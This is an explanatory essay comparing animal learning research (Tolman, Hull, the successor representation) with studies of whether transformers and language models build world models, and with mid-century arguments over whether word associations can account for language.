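In another experiment in 1946, Tolman's group started rats from two opposite arms of the plus-shaped maze. Some always found food in the same place, while others always found it after the same turn. The first group learned much faster, and Tolman concluded that learning a place is simpler and more basic for a rat than learning a turn. Blodgett then trained rats in uniform surroundings with a single reflecting disc as a landmark. When he moved the disc, most of his rats ignored it and made their usual turn. For about a decade, other laboratories reported evidence for both views.

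The psychologist Frank Restle ended the dispute in 1957 by concluding that rats are by nature neither place learners nor turn learners. As Goodman recounts, rats learn places faster when there is plenty to see around the maze, and turns faster when there is little. If both strategies would work, rats usually go to the right place after a little training and repeat the turn after a lot. Stress also makes them more likely to repeat the turn.

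Hull and Tolman had each described a kind of learning that rats really do, and the two kinds depend on different parts of the brain. Rats tend to repeat the turn when researchers temporarily inactivate the hippocampus, and to go to the place when researchers inactivate the dorsolateral striatum, a region deeper in the brain. Damage to one region typically impairs one task and spares the other. Both tasks require the same running, eyesight and hunger, so the difference is probably in the learning itself.

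Tolman had partly anticipated this in 1948, when he wrote that too much repetition, too few landmarks or too strong a motive would leave a rat with a narrow "strip-map", good for only one route. But a rat with a strip-map should still stop taking the route once it no longer wants the food. Researchers test this by pairing the food with a drug that makes the animal ill. Rats that have learned a place then tend to stop going there, while rats that have learned a turn mostly keep making it. The turn-learners' behavior fits Hull's idea of a habit better than a strip-map.

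Computer scientists have since given both processes an exact form. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces the history of this work back to Tolman. A model-based program stores what follows each action, searches through possible sequences of actions and adds up the rewards along each. This is planning, and the program's choices can change as soon as its stored information is updated to show that the food has spoiled or a door has closed. But the search grows very quickly with the number of steps, and three options at every step produce 59,049 sequences of ten steps.

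A model-free program stores only a running estimate of how much reward tends to follow each place or action, and corrects the estimate after each step. It computes very little when it chooses, but it needs new experience before it can adjust to a change, much like an animal acting out of habit. People seem to combine the two methods, and they rely more on the model-free one when a second task distracts them.

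### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed a method that falls between planning and habit. The successor representation is a table of how often each state, such as a place in a maze, is expected to follow each other state. Later visits count for less. If γ is the discount for each step, the entry for starting at s and later being at s′ is

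M(s, s′) = the expected sum of γᵗ over every step t at which the animal is at s′

Take a corridor with three places, A, B and C, which a rat always walks in that order before leaving the maze. With γ = 0.5, the table is:

| Starting place | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of a place is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward at the place that entry refers to. If an experimenter puts a reward of 1 at C, the value of A is 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and the value of B is 0.5. Both values change as soon as the rat learns about the reward, even though it has never walked from A to food.

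A program can learn this table without any reward. After each step, it moves the row for the place it has just left a little closer to a target. The target is 1 for that place plus γ times the row for the next place. For A, the target is (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0.5) = (1, 0.5, 0.25). Like Hull's equation, the rule closes a fraction of the gap between a stored number and a target, but its target is a prediction about places instead of an amount of reward.

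This produces latent learning. While there is no food, every value is zero and the program gains nothing by hurrying, but the table still fills in. After one meal at C, the program can use the table to update the values of A and B as well. A model-free program that had walked the same corridor would have stored only zeros. The first meal would raise its estimate for C, the next run would raise B's, and the run after that would raise A's.

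Blocked routes are harder for the program. Suppose the rat starts at a fork where one branch leads to A and the other leads to D, the first place on a detour that reaches C in three more steps. With food at C, A has the value 0.25 and D has 0.125, so the rat goes to A. The experimenter then closes the door between B and C and places the rat at B until it has learned that the door no longer opens. B's row changes, but A's row still contains 0.25 for C, because the program updates a place's row only when the rat passes through that place. Back at the fork, the rat chooses A and runs toward the closed door. A planner that had stored each step separately would delete the step from B to C, recompute, and take the detour.

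In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) confirmed both results in simulated mazes. Their program immediately found the shortest path to a new reward but failed when a barrier appeared on a familiar route. No choice of learning rates or other settings let it pass the barrier test.

### How well the table fits rats and people

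Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, used neural networks to learn the successor representation's table in simulations of an open arena and of Tolman's 14-unit maze. After 50 unrewarded trials, their programs learned the way to a reward faster than programs without this experience. The simulations also reproduced a 1946 finding that rats benefited more from exploring when each unrewarded run ended at the future location of the food, as Blodgett's runs did, than when the experimenters removed them from wherever they happened to be. The successor representation explains this because its entries depend on how the animal has moved as well as on the layout. Runs that end at the goal leave a table that already favors routes to it.

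The simulations matched the order of the groups but not the numbers. They also relied on an unusual step, in which the program repeatedly practiced staying at the goal, to imitate a rat's time in the goal box. Without this step, learning was slower and less stable. Menezes and colleagues also tested a program they class as model-based, which did not show the same differences between kinds of exploration. But that program learned mainly by replaying remembered moves, without searching ahead through a layout, so its failure is weak evidence against the kind of map Tolman proposed.

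The table also predicts a weakness that researchers have looked for in people. In a task described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each leading to a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped, and choose between the two opening pictures. A planner can handle both changes, while a stored successor table can handle only the swapped rewards. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found in two experiments that people also had more trouble when the sequence changed than when the rewards did. They call this semi-flexible behavior "a subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

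Rats and people do learn detours, though. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) tested nine rats in a real maze and 18 people in a virtual copy. The goal stayed in place while the barriers changed 25 times, with ten trials for each layout. A program using the successor representation predicted the subjects' moves better than a planner or a model-free program in 60 percent of the rats' trials and 70 percent of the people's. At first, this program ran into new barriers much as the model-free one did, but it learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials. People also resembled the planner in some respects during their first trials on a new layout. The comparison does not prove that rats or people store a successor representation, because an animal that switched between planning and habit might behave similarly.

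The choice between "statistics" and "map" is therefore less strict than Hull and Tolman's dispute suggests. Each entry in the successor table is a discounted average of visits, which is a statistic in the plainest sense, yet the table can guide a rat to newly discovered food along a route that never led to food before. Planning can use statistics too. To fix the problem with barriers, Russek and colleagues had a program store T, the probability that each place follows another in one step, and rebuild the table before every choice:

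M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

Here I stands for the starting place, T for one step ahead, T² for two steps, and so on. If the door from B to C closes, the program removes that step from T, and A's row becomes (1, 0.5, 0). The food at C then adds nothing to A's value, so the rat takes the detour.

The probabilities in T are the same kind of record as the counts in the simplest n-gram model, which cover only how often one word follows another. The program can plan around the door because it recombines these probabilities each time it has to choose. Showing that a language model has learned predictive statistics from text therefore does not settle whether it can find a way around a blocked route, which researchers have tested separately.

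## Tests of language models that resemble the maze experiments

The closest counterpart to a blocked maze is an experiment with taxi routes, described in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Vafa, Chen and colleagues used records of taxi rides to build millions of routes through a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a string of tokens giving the starting point, the destination, and a compass direction for every move. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next token. The training data contained no coordinates, street names or ordinary text.

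One model learned only from shortest paths, and another from random walks through the streets. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path for 97 percent of trips that were not in its training data. Both models' top-ranked direction was almost always a legal move.

Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with one in a random legal direction, and the model had to continue from there. They made sure the destination stayed reachable. The table shows how often the models still produced a valid route.

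| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A model that has only associated strings of turns with the turn that usually comes next should do well on ordinary trips and fail after an odd turn, because shortest paths hardly ever contain odd turns. The shortest-path model did exactly this. The random-walk model did much better, but the test was less new to it, because a route with random detours looks a lot like a random walk. When the experimenters instead forced the legal move that the random-walk model ranked lowest, with a 75 percent chance at each step, its success rate fell to 51 percent.

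They also tried to draw the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route left no alternative. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the model's error rate, and it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had an incoherent map rather than a correct one with a few errors added.

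### What the taxi model had stored

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activity over many moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a list of numbers, u, characteristic of that intersection. By comparing new activity with the stored averages, they could tell where the taxi was at least nine times in ten for 99.6 percent of the intersections.

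To find out whether the model used this information, they changed it. They picked two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but in different directions. When the taxi reached X, they altered the activity h at one layer of the network:

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

If the model uses this record to choose its next move, it should now choose the move that leads from T to the destination, even though the taxi's route ended at X. It did so in 93 percent of 200 trials. It never did so without the change, and it did so 8 percent of the time when the inserted intersection was random.

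The model had also learned how the intersections connect. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the activity for an intersection and then gave the model a direction, the activity for the correct next intersection grew more than that for any other intersection for 77 percent of the streets. Another part of the activity indicated the direction of the destination. Without it, the moves were still legal, but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

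The reconstructed map looked so bad because the model stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, where their characteristic patterns overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's pattern can dominate, and the model picks a move that would be legal somewhere else. The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 5.4 percent of those in the trips used to reconstruct the map, but only 0.1 percent of those in ordinary routes.

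Strengthening the correct signal at every move raised the share of routes with no illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Success with forced detours rose only from 63 to 72 percent, so unreliable tracking of position may not explain all of those failures. Still, this model had a broad map and often applied it at the wrong place. Similarly, most people in the virtual sunburst maze could point toward the goal but did not take the path that led there.

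In the shortest-path model, only 12.7 percent of intersections passed the same test of nine correct readings in ten, and the model never completed a trip in the harder version of the detour test. An earlier probe by Vafa and colleagues had identified the intersection in 91 percent of examples for this model, but that figure averages over positions along test routes, so busy intersections count more. The model did have a working sense of direction. This pattern is close to Tolman's strip-map. The two models differed in size, but a larger model trained on slightly varied shortest paths did almost as badly, so the training routes probably account for most of the difference.

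### Predicting orbits without learning about forces

A second experiment changed the task instead of the route. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, even for systems it had never processed. The question was whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which determines the orbits:

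F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The experimenters fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a limited set of examples) to give the force instead of the next position. They then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's answers.

The formulas made no physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information to recover it.

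Someone who thinks the model only continues familiar patterns would have predicted both the accurate orbits and the failure with forces. But Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the experimenters had presented the data. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token. Nothing in the input indicated that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501, and the model had learned this ordering only roughly.

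Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added small errors to the training data so the model would learn to recover from its own mistakes. When the model could draw on 100 past positions, they could read the length and width of the planet's elliptical orbit from the model's activity almost perfectly, but the force only approximately. When they limited the model to the last two positions, the result reversed, and they could read the force almost perfectly. In Newton's theory, two successive positions are enough to work out the next one. With a longer record, the model could fit an ellipse and continue along it, which also gave more accurate predictions.

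Kepler described the orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them, and his work was more than a list of memorized positions. The model with the long record had likewise found a general pattern, but not the one the force test was designed to detect, so its success was narrow. The evidence also comes from a simplified simulation, and reading a quantity from a model's activity doesn't show that the model would use it in a new task.

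Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force task to three commercial language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, but they had not told the models that the values were forces, so the models also had to work out which law to apply.

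### The board inside an Othello model

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current color of discs all over the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules, and it learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy.

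If the model only linked earlier moves to later ones, there would be no reason to expect a record of the board inside it. To look for one, Li and colleagues used a probe, a small program trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. They ran the model on many games, recorded its activity after each move, and trained the probe to give the state of each square from that activity. They then tested the probe on new games. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a separate list of weights for each possible state of a square. For each state, it multiplies the activity by the weights and adds up the results, then picks the state with the highest total.

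Li and colleagues got better results with a nonlinear probe than with a linear one. This left doubt about whether the model itself represented the board, because a powerful probe might compute the board from a record of the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could recover the board if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The model had represented each disc relative to the player whose turn it was. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), linear probes recover the board with more than 99 percent accuracy.

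Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activity. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activity so that the probe reads a disc as belonging to the other player, then check whether the model's predicted moves become those that are legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues steered the model's moves this way, and Nanda and colleagues did so just by adding lists of numbers to the activity. This is strong evidence that the predictions depend on an internal record of the board rather than on a direct link from earlier moves to later ones.

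*MetaOthello* (2026) gives a working definition of a "world model" as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. A representation of the current Othello board fits this definition, but a cognitive map requires more. Representing the current board is like a rat knowing where it is in a maze. To have a map, the rat must also have learned where each path leads, which in Othello corresponds to how each move changes the board.

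Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong in which a group of researchers found that the model computes with a "bag of heuristics", or many separate local rules. One such rule might change the owner of a square when the last move was two squares to its left and the disc between them belonged to the opponent. A person would state a single rule for trapping discs that covers every square and direction. The model seems to use a patchwork of rules, which takes much longer to describe but can still produce a nearly correct board.

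How many positions the patchwork covers depends on the training games. When Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves, a model trained on artificially generated games continued almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Random play covers many positions that good players avoid, and it is easier to produce in bulk. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes datasets of nearly 24 million artificial games and about 133,000 championship games, so the amount of data may matter as much as its variety.

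In their later paper, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to output the full board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on a wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. They concluded that the models had learned just enough about the board to find legal moves. Their results also include some evidence for a broader map. A transformer first trained to predict moves, then fine-tuned to tell which color had more discs, was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights. Predicting legal moves does not require counting discs, so some of what the model had learned carried over to a new task.

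The taxi model shows how both findings can be true. It stored intersections with the same legal moves close together, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell almost all of them apart. They think the grouping helps the model, because it will usually still make a legal move if it confuses two such intersections.

### Models trained on ordinary text

The taxi, orbit and Othello models are small and learned from a single kind of data. There is less direct evidence about models trained on ordinary text. *From Tokens to States* cites a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that linear probes can read the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama 2's internal activity. The encoded locations form a literal map, but finding it with a probe does not show that the model can use it to plan a route.

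Vafa and colleagues tested several language models with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. They then gave it pairs of clue sets that left the same arrangements possible. The same further statements should be acceptable after both sets, but GPT-4 often accepted a statement after one and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test, so it was not solving the puzzles by keeping a consistent record of which arrangements remained possible.

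A model may also have a suitable representation and not use it. According to *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), Lepori and colleagues argued the same year that the representations a language model builds from its prompt may not be accessible when it makes later predictions. Blodgett's experiment with rats raised the same distinction between learning and performance.

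### Latent learning in models

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) used Blodgett's and Tolman's work to design tests of whether a model can learn something irrelevant to its current task and use it later for a different one.

In one test, a transformer learned 4,096 codes, each of which replaced 40 input symbols with other symbols. The training data contained the full definition of every code and many examples of encoded messages, but for some codes the experimenters left certain symbols out of all the examples. After training, the model could recite the definitions, and it could encode the missing symbols correctly when the definition was in its prompt. Without the definition in its prompt, it scored close to zero on those symbols. Blodgett's rats started using what they had learned after only one meal in the maze, but this model could not combine its knowledge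 of the definitions with its ability to apply them.

Another test used simulated mazes, each containing 20 objects. A program learned to find 15 of the objects on request. It passed the other five many times during training but never had to go to them. When Lampinen and colleagues later made these five the goals, the program did much worse than with the familiar goals.

Both results fit the view that a model learns links from particular cues to particular responses. Another test supports this view more specifically. The model learned facts about invented categories and was then asked questions whose answers followed from those facts. It did fairly well when associations were enough to find the answer, for example when most similar animals have wings, but its performance dropped when the experimenters chose wrong options with the same associations as the right one.

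They then added a memory by placing a relevant training example in the model's prompt before each question, usually along with several irrelevant ones. This almost completely solved the code test. It also helped with the mazes, though the program still found the untrained objects far less often than the trained ones. Irrelevant examples alone made little difference. The model also had to learn how to use the relevant examples. When the training documents never showed a fact together with its use, the model scored only about 6 percent on the code test, even with the memory.

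In these experiments, the researchers selected the relevant example themselves. A working system would have to find it among everything it has stored, which may be harder. The comparison with animals is also weaker than Lampinen and colleagues suggest, because the experiments they cite, with sated rats, gave conflicting results.

### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of latent learning in language models is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as the composer of a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*. When the sentences gave the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first, the results were 50 percent in the trained direction and zero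 in reverse. Given a reversed question, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because Berglund and colleagues did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

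Hull's kind of connection predicts this result, because a link from a stimulus to a response is not also a link from the response to the stimulus. A looser notion of association, in which two items simply go together, does not predict it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a result corresponding to Hull's one-way link for a simplified transformer, in which training on facts in one direction leaves the weights needed for the reversed question at zero. But language models easily reverse the original sentence when it is in the prompt, so they can draw the inference.

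A reversed sentence is a fair test only if it is still true. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of "A is B" does not always give a valid statement. Every dog is a mammal, for example, but not every mammal is a dog. The tests with invented people avoid this problem because each description fits only one person.

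The reversal curse also affects models newer than GPT-3. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that Gemma 3, a model with four billion weights, scored near zero on reversed facts after ordinary next-token training. Its score on reversed facts about the invented people rose to 45 percent when training also included sentences with a missing part for the model to fill in. This worked only if the missing part was sometimes the name that the reversed question would ask for. The model's activity for a fact and for its reverse remained very different, as if it had stored them as two separate entries. The added training had apparently created a second connection in the other direction, which is roughly how a stimulus-response theorist would explain the improvement.

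Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tried another approach with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable model from 2025. They fine-tuned it on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write out its reasoning before answering. The model could then combine two facts, such as that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, about as well as when it had all the facts in its prompt. This carried over to a separate set of facts that the reasoning training had not used.

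The model improved less on pure reversals and stayed well below the level it reached when the facts were in its prompt. One example of its written reasoning shows how it sometimes succeeded. Asked to name a record-breaking diver, it recalled one fictional person after another, with their descriptions, and rejected those who did not match. Every step went from name to description, the direction it had learned. An "only associations" account can explain each step, but it needs an added procedure that proposes candidates, compares them with the question and stops at a match, which lets the model answer a question for which it has no direct connection.

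### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might seem unable to plan. A simple "just statistics" account predicts that a model writing a rhyming couplet will compose most of the second line without regard to the ending and look for a rhyme only when it gets there.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, they found activity corresponding to "rabbit" and to another possible rhyme, "habit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though this did not rhyme. The choice of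 ending therefore affected the words before it.

There is some evidence that this kind of anticipation is more general. *From Tokens to States* cites a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues, who found that a model's activity at the prompt already carries information about features of its entire response. The finding does not show that the model uses this information, which is why Lindsey and colleagues' interventions matter.

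The rhyme result rules out the simple account, but it can be explained without a cognitive map. The model chose a word and wrote a single line that ended with it. Associations may well have supplied the candidates, since "rabbit" goes with "carrot" and rhymes with "grab it". The early activity for "rabbit" resembles Hull's anticipatory goal response. The evidence that it guided behavior is stronger than the evidence from the dogs' saliva, because the activity appeared before the model wrote the line, and researchers could change the line by changing the activity.

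## How many word associations it takes to cover new sentences

Forcing detours on a taxi model tests only that model. In the 1950s and 1960s, critics of behaviorism made a more general argument. They said that no chain of learned links between words could produce the sentences people produce, however long the training, because it would need too many links. Language models handle many new sentences, so if the argument is sound, they must be doing more than following such a chain.

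### Why word order is a problem for chains

In a chain, each response provides the stimulus for the next. When a typist types "th", for example, the feeling of striking "t" would trigger the "h". In 1951 the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley argued that skilled movements are too fast to work this way. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* explains that in typing or playing an instrument, the gap between two movements is often shorter than the time feedback from the first would take to trigger the second. Lashley's examples came from human behavior, so his critique had less influence on research with animals.

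Lashley also pointed out that the same elements occur in many orders. The words "pat", "tap" and "apt" take the same three keystrokes, but "t" follows "a" in "pat", while "p" follows it in the other two. He concluded that the brain prepares several responses at once and that a separate plan puts them in order.

The argument from speed concerns nerves and muscles, so it doesn't apply to a language model. The argument from order does apply, but it is easy to answer. If the stimulus includes the letter before "a", then "pa" can lead to "t" and "ta" to "p". The question is then how much context the associations need.

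Chomsky argued in 1956 and 1957 that no fixed number of word associations is enough to cover English. "If" pairs with a later "then", "either" pairs with a later "or", and a speaker can put one pair inside another, as in "If either the bridge is closed or the ferry is full, then we stay". English grammar sets no limit on this nesting.

A chain cannot keep track of unlimited nesting because it has a limited number of states. If a stands for each opening word and b for each closing word, a correct string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A device with ten states can be given eleven strings, from one a to eleven a's. At least two of these strings must leave it in the same state, say those with four and nine a's, and from then on it must treat them alike. If it accepts four a's followed by four b's, it also accepts nine a's followed by four b's, which leaves five openings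 unclosed. Adding states allows deeper nesting before the same mistake occurs.

This proof assumes that nesting has no limit and that the device must accept all the grammatical sentences and no others. In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller concede that every device with bounded memory fails to meet that standard, "man presumably included". So a chain is not a grammar of English, but it might still describe a speaker, who also loses track after a few levels of nesting. Chomsky and Miller needed a different argument to rule that out.

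### The estimate for a childhood

Miller and Chomsky considered a learner that predicts each word from the k words before it. With a vocabulary of D words, there are Dᵏ possible contexts. Their example was a sentence that begins "The people who called and wanted to rent your house" and, after six more words about going away next year, continues "are from California". The verb "are", the seventeenth word, has to agree with "people", the second. The learner therefore needs a context of at least 15 words. With a vocabulary of only 1,000, this makes

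1,000¹⁵ = 10⁴⁵ contexts.

They then made the task much easier by supposing that the child learns sequences of grammatical categories instead of words, with about four categories likely at each point. That leaves 4¹⁵, or about 10⁹, values to learn. They put the length of a childhood at 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, so the child would have to learn ten values every second, awake or asleep, and would have to hear each sequence several times to estimate its value reliably.

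The estimate assumes that the child learns each value separately, from occurrences of that exact sequence. Miller and Chomsky had partly dropped this assumption when they replaced words with categories, so that what the child learned about one word also applied to similar words. This reduced the number of values by a factor of 10³⁶, and they did not ask how much further the same approach could reduce it.

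A model can be trained even if it has a very large number of adjustable values. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights, 70 times the number that Miller and Chomsky found absurd. But its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens, 20,000 times the number of words a child would hear at one word per second for 10⁸ seconds. Llama 2 therefore does not show that a child could learn this way, and the dispute over innate grammar is separate.

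### Two formal results from the 1960s

In 1968 the psychologists Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett and the philosopher Jerry Fodor published a formal argument against associationism. According to them, associationism allows associations only between items that could appear in a description of the behavior itself. In language, this rule allows links between words or sounds, but not between words and abstract symbols that nobody utters.

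Their counterexample was a mirror-image language, in which the second half of each string reverses the first, as in "abba" and "baab". People can learn the pattern, and it is easy to state with an abstract symbol X. You start with X, replace it with aXa or bXb as often as you like, then delete it. X never appears in a finished string, so the rule they attributed to associationism excludes it.

The result depends on that rule, which not every associationist would accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* gives the basic idea as the claim that some psychological states come together more easily than others, partly because they have been paired before. This allows links between unobservable states. A neural network has many internal quantities that do not stand for single words, so the argument does not apply to it.

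The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought the linguists had claimed far more than they had proved. Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, proposed training a rat in a maze with a black or white card at every choice point. A black card means that the rat should repeat its last turn, and a white card means that it should switch. If the stimulus is the card together with the rat's previous turn, four connections are enough:

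| Previous turn | Card | Reinforced turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Black | Left |
| Left | White | Right |
| Right | Black | Right |
| Right | White | Left |

These four connections work in a maze of any length. After 100 cards, the correct turn depends on whether the number of white cards so far is odd or even, so the first card still matters. A table that used only the last few cards would fail. Nobody had tried the task with rats, but two of Suppes's colleagues trained two pigeons to respond this way, with a signal to remind the birds of their previous response. The birds made several hundred responses in a row with errors on fewer than 1 percent.

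Suppes proved that the same method works for any finite automaton that can reach all its states. A finite automaton is a device that moves between a fixed number of internal states according to a table. Each state becomes a response, and the stimulus is the previous response together with the new input. The trainer reinforces the response specified in the table, so a correct connection never weakens. On every trial after the first few, the learner has at least some small chance of acquiring a missing connection. The number of connections is finite, so the probability that it has learned them all approaches 1.

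One of Suppes's examples was column addition. The internal state is whether there is a 1 to carry, and the input is a pair of digits, so 2 × 100 = 200 entries cover the addition of two numbers of any length. Suppes noted that teachers usually have beginners say the carry aloud, which turns the internal state into a response. A language model can do something similar, since each token it produces becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one.

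The theorem shows that a fixed set of stimulus-response connections can handle endless new inputs, which critics had often denied. But the trainer has to know the automaton's table in advance, and training might take extremely long. Suppes said he was not describing how children learn. Speakers also say nothing aloud to mark that a plural subject still needs its verb. A stimulus-response theorist would have to posit a hidden response for this, much as Hull posited slight chewing movements in a rat. In *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, Suppes replied to a critic that formal versions of the theory had never been stated wholly in terms of observable events.

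His result does not conflict with the argument about mirror-image languages, because no finite automaton can handle mirror images of unlimited length. A finite automaton can handle them up to a fixed length if it has enough states. For strings of 40 letters made up of a's and b's, it must distinguish every possible first half, which takes 2²⁰, or about a million, states. Stimulus-response learning could produce such an automaton in principle, but Miller and Chomsky's objection about the number of things to learn would still apply.

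### Counting word sequences in real text

An n-gram model is close to the learner that Miller and Chomsky described. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows what it misses when n is small. After "London is the biggest city in", a model that uses two words of context has only "city in" to go on, so it has no reason to prefer England to France. The obvious remedy is a longer context, but the table then grows very quickly. With 50,000 words, the number of possible four-word contexts is

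50,000⁴ = 6.25 × 10¹⁸.

Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. Even if every position in that text supplied a different context, the text would cover only about one in three million possible contexts, so most have no count.

Nearly all possible contexts are nonsense, such as "of of carpet the", so most contexts in a new text could still have a count. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) measured how often real contexts recur. They sorted every position in a 1.4-trillion-token text alphabetically by what follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can count a phrase of any length by finding the first and the last. The sorted list replaces a table of counts, which would fill 28 terabytes for the five-word sequences in that text.

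For each token in a set of new documents, the program searched for the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in 360 billion tokens of other text. In more than 90 percent of cases, the last four tokens had occurred there in the same order. But in half the cases, the longest match was six tokens or fewer. The old objection is correct, but it begins to apply at about six or seven tokens instead of four, which is still far fewer than the 15 words between "people" and "are".

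The program used the longest match each time and gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a standard five-gram model. When at least 15 tokens matched, it did so more than 75 percent of the time. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts.

### Sharing information across similar words

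In 1957 Chomsky gave an example that seemed to rule out statistical models. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but the same words in reverse order are not. Neither sequence had ever occurred in English, so he concluded that any statistical model would rate them as equally "remote" from English.

Hao (2025) points out in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* that this follows only if the model estimates a sentence's probability by counting how often the whole sentence has occurred, in which case both counts are zero. No language model has worked this way, because it would be useless for any new sentence.

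The computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested the example in 2000 with a model that sorts words into classes. It predicts the next word from the previous one in two steps, using

P(next word | previous word) = sum over classes c of P(c | previous word) × P(next word | c)

If "green" leads to a certain class of words 80 percent of the time, and "ideas" makes up 0.1 percent of that class, then that class alone gives "ideas" a probability of 0.0008 after "green", even if the two words have never occurred together. Pereira used 16 classes, which his program learned from newspaper text without grammatical labels. The model made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as its reverse.

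Sharing also makes the model much smaller. A full table of word pairs for 50,000 words has 2.5 billion entries, while a model with 16 classes needs only 1.6 million.

Hao argues that Chomsky and his critics agree. Chomsky later explained that his target was a theory of learning that does not explain how a learner generalizes beyond the sentences it has encountered, and every language model generalizes in some way. This is a fair account of Chomsky's later position, but his 1957 claim was about "any statistical model", and Pereira's model is a counterexample to that claim. Pereira's model does not answer the objection about distant words, however, because it uses only one word of context and so cannot make "are" agree with a distant "people".

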